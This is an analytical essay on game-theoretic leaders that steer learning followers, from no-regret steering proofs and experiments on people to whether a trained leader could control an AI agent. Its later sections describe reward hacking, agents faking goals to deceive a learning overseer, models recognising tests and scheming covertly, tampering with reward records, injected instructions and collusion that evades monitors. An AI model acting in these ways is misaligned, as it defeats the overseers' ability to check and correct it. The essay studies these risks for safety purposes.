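The approach requires a follower with a fixed, smooth learning rule that has no memory. The leader must also observe the probabilities in the follower's strategy, which it can only estimate if it sees single moves. If the follower accepts a loss now for a gain later, the condition that makes so few observations sufficient no longer holds.

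### Leaders trained on models of people

The rule by which people learn is unknown, but a neural network can imitate it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a leader on such a network and then tested the leader on real people. In their main task, a person repeatedly chooses the left or right square on a screen and learns whether the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the leader decides which squares will give a reward. It tries to make the person favour a target side, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the task.

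Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task without such a leader. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the leader against it. When the leader was paired with a real person, the network processed that person's choices and rewards as they happened, and the leader used the network's internal state to predict the person's next choice.

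The 157 people in the test chose the target side 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that equal numbers of rewards would suggest. The leader achieved this by timing the rewards. If it places all 25 right-hand rewards when a person is 80 per cent likely to choose left, the person finds only about five of them. If it places the 25 left-hand rewards at similar moments, the person finds about 20. The leader meets its quota, but left seems more rewarding to the person.

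The leader achieved 76.4 per cent against the network itself, so about three quarters of its effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may explain some of the loss. A more general danger is that the network learns from people facing ordinary rewards, while the leader searches for unusual ones, where the network's predictions are least reliable.

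The method also influenced people's behaviour in two other tasks. In one, people had to hold back a response, and in the other, they exchanged money with a partner. For the money task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one leader to produce an unfair split and another to produce a fair one.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used imitation for a cooperative purpose. In its game, a leader repeatedly distributes resources from a common pool. Each player can keep its share or return it with interest, and the pool can sustain everyone only if players return enough. The researchers trained neural networks to play like people, trained the leader with these simulated players, and then let it distribute resources to human groups.

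The trained leader produced a larger surplus than two simpler approaches, giving unconditionally and rewarding only players who had given back. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily cut off players who kept their share. Koster and colleagues studied its behaviour and wrote a simple rule that performed about as well, which people could understand and use without the trained leader. An earlier project by Koster and others, published in 2022, tested whether people would prefer an economic mechanism designed by a trained agent. Most players voted for the agent's way of sharing the returns from an investment game.

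In these games the experimenters set what each person could earn, so they knew a good deal about the followers' goals even though they didn't know how the followers learned.

### Shapers and unfamiliar learning rules

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their method on followers whose learning rule they knew. They recorded 1,000 simulated Q-learners, fitted the network to these records, and trained a leader against the network. The leader then got actual Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.8 per cent for the network. It matched an earlier method that used the fact that the follower was a Q-learner. This shows that a leader doesn't need the formula for a learning rule if it has plenty of records of that rule in action.

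A leader's task is harder when it has no records of the follower's learning rule. The earlier scores for M-FOS, SHAPER and ShapeLLM all come from tests against the kind of learner that the leader trained with, so they provide no evidence that these leaders would succeed with an unfamiliar learning rule. Balaguer and colleagues tested such a transfer by training their leader on simulated players and then using it with people. Shen and colleagues' supervisor transferred to new language models, but these were frozen, so the test covered unfamiliar policies, not unfamiliar ways of learning.

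A leader's payoff can depend a lot on how the follower learns. A leader that alternates one episode of tit-for-tat with one of defection earns −0.55 per round against a follower that learns in small steps. A follower that best-responds to the leader's previous episode defects while the leader plays tit-for-tat, which gives the leader about −2, and cooperates while the leader defects, which gives the leader 0. The leader then averages about −1 per round, no better than steady mutual cooperation.

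### Steering every no-regret learner

A leader can avoid modelling the learning rule if it has a guarantee about the results of that learning. Let v_t(x) be the payoff, payments included, that the follower would get from strategy x in round t, and let x_t be the strategy it actually uses. Its *regret* after T rounds is

max_x Σ_t v_t(x) − Σ_t v_t(x_t),

the amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have beaten its actual play. For a no-regret learner, regret divided by T shrinks to zero. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, show that this is all a leader has to know about how its followers learn.

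The leader chooses a Nash equilibrium in which each follower plays a single action. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it pays follower i

p_i = d_i (α + 1 − D),

where d_i is the probability that follower i plays its target action, D is the probability that all the others play theirs, and α is a small bonus. The payment compensates a follower for playing its part while the others do not.

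In the stag hunt above, dividing the payoffs by 5 gives a hunter 1 if its partner hunts and 0 if its partner gathers, while a gatherer gets 0.8 or 0.4. If α = 0.1, the leader pays a hunter 0.1 when its partner hunts and 1.1 when its partner gathers. Hunting is then worth 1.1 in both cases, so it is always the better choice. Once both followers hunt, the leader pays each of them only 0.1.

In any game, these payments make the target action better than every alternative by at least α, so each departure from it adds at least α to the follower's regret. Suppose two followers each have regret of at most √T over T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1, each can depart at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 times, or in 10 per cent of rounds. The average payment to each is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Over 100 million rounds, the leader can set α to 0.01, which lowers the limits to 1 per cent of rounds and an average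 payment of 0.02.

The limit on the total payment still rises, from 2,000 to 2 million per follower. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game and every length of play. They construct followers that keep playing an inferior equilibrium. Whenever the leader pays enough to make that equilibrium unprofitable, the followers take more than half a unit from the leader and later return to the equilibrium. A budget of B runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the followers' regret stays small enough that they count as no-regret learners.

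The average payment can shrink to zero because the target is an equilibrium. Once the others follow their target strategies, a follower loses nothing by following its own, so the stake Δ in the budget condition is zero. If the target were not an equilibrium, the leader would have to keep paying.

Games with several moves are harder, because the leader may see only the moves followers make, not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. The situations that call for a payment may also be rare, so the payment has to be large when one occurs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed limit on the payment per round, steering fails in some such games. If the limit can grow with T, steering works, but slowly. Cutting the bounds by a factor of ten then takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times in a one-move game. To reach an equilibrium in which followers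 randomise, the leader may also have to recommend actions to them.

The leader must know the game and a bound on the followers' regret. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) removes the need to know the game when the followers are a large population of interchangeable agents, such as drivers on a road network. The leader does not initially know the followers' rewards or how their actions change their state. It keeps a set of all the environments that fit its observations, finds the policy that gives the best result in the most favourable of them, and steers the population towards that policy. The policy either works as well as predicted or produces observations that narrow the set.

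The leader rarely changes its target, so the followers have time to adapt to each one. The followers must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, which online gradient ascent guarantees. If they have no rewards of their own, the average payment shrinks to zero. If they do, the leader pays enough to cancel the differences between those rewards, plus an extra amount that shrinks to zero on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, for example, it would add 0.7 to an action that is worth 0.3 to the follower and 0.1 to one that is worth 0.9. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

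In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also steer followers while learning their preferences, but they assume that the followers respond by playing an equilibrium, so they don't need to consider how the followers learn.

### Learners outside the guarantee

Huang and colleagues chose Markovian followers partly because the no-regret assumption excludes many common learners. Low regret usually requires a learner to carefully consider its whole history, but people give too much weight to recent experience, and many policy-gradient methods use only the current policy and reward.

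Followers in the shaping experiments also fell short of the standard while being shaped. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS's naive follower and ShapeLLM's follower both earned less than they would have by always defecting, so their regret was at least 0.14 and 0.9 per round, respectively. A follower with a frozen policy may have high regret for as long as it plays, because it never corrects its mistakes.

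A follower that plans ahead can also fall outside the class. Regret compares its payoff with what it could have earned from the payments the leader actually offered, so a follower that turns down a profitable payment in the hope of a larger one builds up regret. If it holds out long enough, the bound on its departures no longer applies.

Even for a true no-regret learner, the guarantee is weak over short periods. With two followers, a regret of √T and only 100 rounds, the leader's best choice of α under the same calculation is about 0.32. Each follower may then depart from the target in almost a third of the rounds, and the average payment may be as high as 0.63, in a game where no follower can earn more than 1.

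## Can a trained leader control an AI agent? The argument premise by premise

A guarantee that allows a follower to leave its target in almost a third of 100 rounds does not amount to control if a single departure could do serious harm. But that guarantee is only part of the case for controlling AI agents with trained leaders.

Developers may not know how to give a powerful agent the goals they want, or how to find out which goals it has. The argument is that they don't need this knowledge if a second system, the leader, can arrange the agent's incentives, surroundings or instructions so that the agent's own best response is acceptable. Some leaders need little information about the follower. M-FOS does not need the follower's rewards or learning rule, and RE-HG infers a reward function from behaviour. The leader can also be much smaller than the agents it directs, as the Conductor was, which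 should make it easier to test. And it can respond at every step, which human overseers cannot.

The argument needs five premises:

1. The leader's objective captures what its designers want.
2. The leader can commit to a strategy, and the follower sees the commitment and believes it.
3. What the leader learned on simulated or earlier followers holds for this one.
4. The follower responds as a learner and does not try to influence what the leader learns about it.
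5. The leader's levers stay out of the follower's reach.

### The leader's objective

A capable leader makes the follower serve whatever objective the leader has, including a wrong one. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month and reports 80 of them, and its developers train a leader to reduce the number of reported errors. The leader could reward the agent for working more carefully. But if a smaller reward is enough to make the agent report fewer of its errors, a well-trained leader will reward that instead.

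Developers already see this kind of failure, called *reward hacking*, when they train language models. Garrido-Merchán describes it as a follower exploiting a badly specified commitment, as a contractor might exploit a badly written contract. A trained leader adds a second opportunity for reward hacking, because the leader can exploit its designers' objective while the follower exploits the rewards the leader sets.

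The behaviour M-FOS learns depends heavily on its objective. When it maximised its own return, it learned extortion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes experiments in which it instead maximised the average return of all players, and play settled on mutual cooperation with every partner tested. But the prisoner's dilemma comes with a table of everyone's payoffs, and nobody has such a table for an agent that writes software or negotiates contracts.

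Designers could give the leader a narrow job, such as keeping the agent's spending below $1,000, which is much easier to specify than everything the agent should do well. But a narrow objective omits other things the designers care about. This one would give the leader no incentive to stop the agent from staying within its budget by persuading another agent to pay.

Designers can also limit how far the leader moves the follower. Garrido-Merchán compares the usual penalty on a language model for departing from the original model to a limited-liability clause. A similar penalty could keep a leader from pushing its follower far from behaviour that people have already checked. This would limit the damage from a wrong objective, but also how much the leader could correct a follower that already behaved badly.

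### Commitment

A developer can commit a leader to a strategy by freezing its parameters, but Garrido-Merchán points out that a leader is not committed if its owner can retrain it. The methods that keep updating the leader as they learn about the follower protect it against a wrong model of the follower but weaken its commitment, because a follower that understands the updates can hold out for a better strategy than the leader's present one.

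The follower must also see the leader's strategy, but it may see only a few of the leader's moves. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that the ideal Stackelberg commitment can then be far from the best choice. In the Up/Down game, the ideal commitment is to play Up just under half the time, which earns the leader almost 3.5 if the follower knows the strategy. If the follower instead sees nine moves and goes Left when most of them were Up, it goes Left about half the time by chance, and the leader earns only 2.5. If the leader plays Up 20 per cent of the time, the same follower goes Left in only 2 per cent of cases, and the leader earns 3.16.

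Another problem is that developers often test agents in invented scenarios, so an agent that knows this has reason to doubt the rewards and penalties it is told about.

A simple learner adapts to rewards as they arrive, so it does not need to believe anything about what the leader will do later. Commitment matters most for followers that reason about the leader's future actions, which more capable agents are more likely to do. Even then, the leader may not have to commit to a complete strategy. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) analyses leaders that can only rule out some of their actions, and concludes that the precise form of commitment matters more than commitment itself. In the Up/Down game, the leader can earn 3 just by ruling out Up.

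A developer could do something similar by deleting an option from the leader's program. People also make promises credible through contracts and reputation, but Garrido-Merchán lists the use of such devices by learning systems as an open problem.

### Training on other followers

Many leaders that shape a follower's whole course of learning practised on thousands or even millions of new followers. Nobody can restart the training of a powerful AI agent that often. The practice may also be dangerous, as the Cooperative AI Foundation article notes with the example of self-driving cars. The leader therefore has to learn from stand-ins, such as simulations, smaller models or earlier versions of the agent.

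Skills learned on stand-ins sometimes carry over to the real agent. The leader that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a model of human choices kept about three quarters of its effect with real people. But a stand-in may lack the ability that makes the real agent hard to control. If small models never pretend to have goals other than their own, a leader trained on them gets no practice against this pretence, and its success with them is no evidence that it could control an agent that does pretend.

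The restart problem is less serious for an agent whose parameters stay fixed. A language model with fixed parameters adapts only within a conversation, so each new conversation restarts it. Developers can run thousands of conversations with the actual agent. Shen and colleagues trained their supervisor against a frozen agent in much this way. A leader needs to repeat the agent's training only if it aims to change what the agent permanently learns.

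A leader can also correct its model of the agent once it works with the real one, as RE-HG does after every update. This helps with mistakes that leave time for correction. If each update carried a 0.1 per cent risk of provoking something irreversible, the chance of at least one such event would be 39 per cent over 500 updates, the number in RE-HG's building experiment.

### Followers that pretend to have other goals

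The artificial followers in most shaping experiments never try to influence their leader, but people sometimes do. Some human players respond to extortion by harming both themselves and the extortioner, which may make the extortioner relent. The artificial agents playing against M-FOS did not learn to do this, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation article.

A follower can also mislead a leader that is trying to learn its preferences. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defender who can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher attacks one. Prices for wildlife products vary, so the poacher is equally likely to have the payoffs of type A or type B, and only the poacher knows which.

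| Defender patrols | Poacher attacks | Defender's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the defender's best commitment is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. If the poacher breaks the tie in the defender's favor, it attacks area 1 and the defender earns 0.5. Against type B, the defender's best commitment is to divide the patrols equally, which earns it 0.

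A defender could learn a poacher's type by watching how he responds to different patrols, if he responds honestly. But a type A poacher gains by responding as type B would, so the defender cannot tell the types apart. The defender then divides the patrols equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and earns (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 instead of 0. The defender earns 0 instead of 0.5.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, proved that a follower that acts on false payoffs can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin value*, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can quickly calculate which false payoffs to use if it knows the leader's payoffs.

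In the Up/Down game, the leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 2, its maximin value, by always playing Up. At the leader's best commitment, an honest follower gets about 0.5. If the follower instead behaves as though its threshold were 0.01 rather than 0.5, the leader settles just below 0.01. The follower then gets about 0.99, and the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.01. In another game, constructed by Birmpas and colleagues, an honest follower can get 0.1 while the leader gets 0.9, but a deceptive follower gets nearly everything.

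A follower that deceives the leader crudely, by punishing every leader strategy except the one it wants, might be detected because no real set of payoffs may explain its responses. Birmpas and colleagues proved that the follower can always avoid this inconsistency by finding false payoffs that lead to the same outcome and responding exactly as they imply. A leader that infers goals from behaviour, as RE-HG does, would then tend to recover the false goal.

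Gan and colleagues propose choosing the leader's strategy for each apparent type so that followers do not gain by pretending. In the poaching example, the defender responds to apparent type B by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time. A real type B then attacks area 2, and the defender loses only about 0.005. To pass as type B, a type A poacher would also have to attack area 2, where he would get about −1/3, so he does better to be honest. (The paper gives his payoff as −1, but the table implies −1/3.) The defender now averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 when deceived.

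This remedy assumes that the poacher keeps up the pretence after the defender has finished learning. If he drops it and attacks area 1, he still earns about 1. The leader also needs a list of the possible types and their payoffs, and the best set of strategies can be hard to compute. With n types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem can be solved efficiently when there are only a few types, or when the leader may randomise between strategies for each apparent type and must make honesty every type's best choice.

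Other guarantees don't require the leader to know the follower's goals. In the Up/Down game, the leader can secure a payoff of 2 whatever the follower does. For an AI agent, the corresponding strategy is the one that works best if the agent does the worst it can, which may mean giving it very little to do. Steering methods for no-regret learners offer stronger guarantees, but their assumptions may not cover an agent that turns down good payments to mislead its leader.

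A follower's deception can even help the leader. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation more than it does. This persuades the leader to commit to cooperation, and the follower cooperates too to keep up the pretence, so each gets −1 instead of −2. An AI agent that always had to pretend to have good goals would also always have to behave well. But an agent that could tell when it had to pretend might behave badly the rest of the time.

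### Followers that recognise tests

Language models are getting better at telling when someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so someone who read only those remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

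In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the models carry information about the difference, but not that they act on it.

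Other experiments suggest that they sometimes do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. Removing the model's reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) adds that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may come from recognising the test. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences there.

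A leader that learns from trials is exposed to both errors, and the follower can benefit without recognising every trial. Suppose an agent gains 1 by misbehaving in real use and loses 9 if it misbehaves in a test. It misbehaves only when the chance that a task is a test is below 10 per cent. If 20 per cent of its tasks are tests and it cannot tell which, it always behaves well. But suppose it can spot three quarters of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test. Only about 6 per cent of the remaining tasks are tests, so it misbehaves in all of them. Developers would have to raise the share of tests to about 31 per cent to deter it.

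The agent would still reveal itself by misbehaving in the quarter of tests it failed to spot. Present models also have a limited ability to tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports an earlier finding that the best model did better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline. It also notes that a model's ability to detect tests and its tendency to change behaviour in response can vary partly independently, so better detection doesn't imply an equal rise in deception.

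Developers can make tests harder to recognise too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs that GPT-5.2 recognised a test were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use. When the tests closely simulated real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. Leaders should probably train in such simulations. But real use is harder to simulate closely for a leader than for an ordinary test, because the leader's unusual incentives may themselves make the agent suspicious.

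### Control of the levers

A leader influences a follower through a reward signal, the settings of an environment, or messages. If the follower can change the reward record, it can give itself reward, and the leader's incentives stop working. A leader therefore has little control over a follower that can break into the system that runs these channels.

Several agents together pose a further problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. It warns that agents may manipulate a shared environment or coordinate through messages that look harmless, and that an overseer who reads every message might still not detect this. Controlling each follower separately would then fail to control the group. The paper aims to anticipate threats before they become common, so it is better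 evidence that such failures are possible than of how often they occur.

Ordinary security practice is a partial answer. Developers can run the leader on a separate machine, give each agent only the access its task requires, and keep a reward record that no agent can edit. These measures do not depend on knowing an agent's goals.

But they cannot block every way for the follower to influence the leader, because the leader has to observe the follower. A follower that cannot change the reward record can still influence its reward by making poor work look good. If the leader is a language model, the follower's output could also contain text that the leader treats as an instruction.

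### One safeguard among several

A trained leader can be useful even if it can't control an agent on its own. Shen and colleagues trained a supervisor that corrected drift in agents that had no reason to resist correction, and drift may be a common problem even if deliberate resistance is rare. Cai and colleagues, whose survey includes Stackelberg methods, warn against treating game-theoretic methods as substitutes for human oversight and governance.

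How much a leader adds to other safeguards depends on whether it fails in the same situations as they do. Suppose a leader fails to prevent 20 per cent of an agent's harmful actions, and a separate monitor misses 20 per cent of those, so that 4 per cent get past both. If the agent evades both by recognising when nobody is testing it, the monitor may miss every action that the leader failed to prevent, and 20 per cent still get through. A leader therefore adds more to safeguards that do not rely on observed behaviour, such as limits on what the agent can access.

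*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that when a model may behave differently in tests than in real use, an auditor should limit safety claims to the conditions that the evidence covers. For a trained leader, that could mean claiming control only for the kinds of follower, incentives and stakes in its tests.

### Manipulation

A leader can also use these methods to exploit its follower. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies followers that use UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours actions with high average rewards. A deceptive leader first rewards one action until its average looks good. The leader then switches to a strategy that benefits itself but makes that action no longer the follower's best response. In a defined class of games, this earns the leader more than the best honest commitment.

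A leader in the Up/Down game could try something similar by playing Down for 100 rounds while the follower goes Right and earns 1 each time. If the leader then switches to Up, Right earns the follower 0 and the leader 4. After another 50 rounds of Right, the follower's average reward for that action is still 0.67, so the follower may be slow to change.

Manipulation also depends on fewer of the premises than control does. A company that wants people to spend more time on its platform can measure its objective exactly. It does not need users to believe a commitment, it can try its methods on millions of people, and few of them will know enough about the leader to pretend to have different preferences. Experiments in which leaders steered people's choices are therefore closer to this use than to controlling a capable agent.

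The Cooperative AI Foundation article suggests defences against extortion such as training agents against extortionate opponents, refusing to deal with such opponents, and reporting them to a trusted authority. It also warns that if defence requires ever more sophisticated learning, those with the most computing power will be the best protected.

Feigning preferences can also be a defence. Birmpas and colleagues' reasoning implies that a shopping assistant dealing with a seller's trained agent would benefit from acting as though its user were willing to pay less than they really are.
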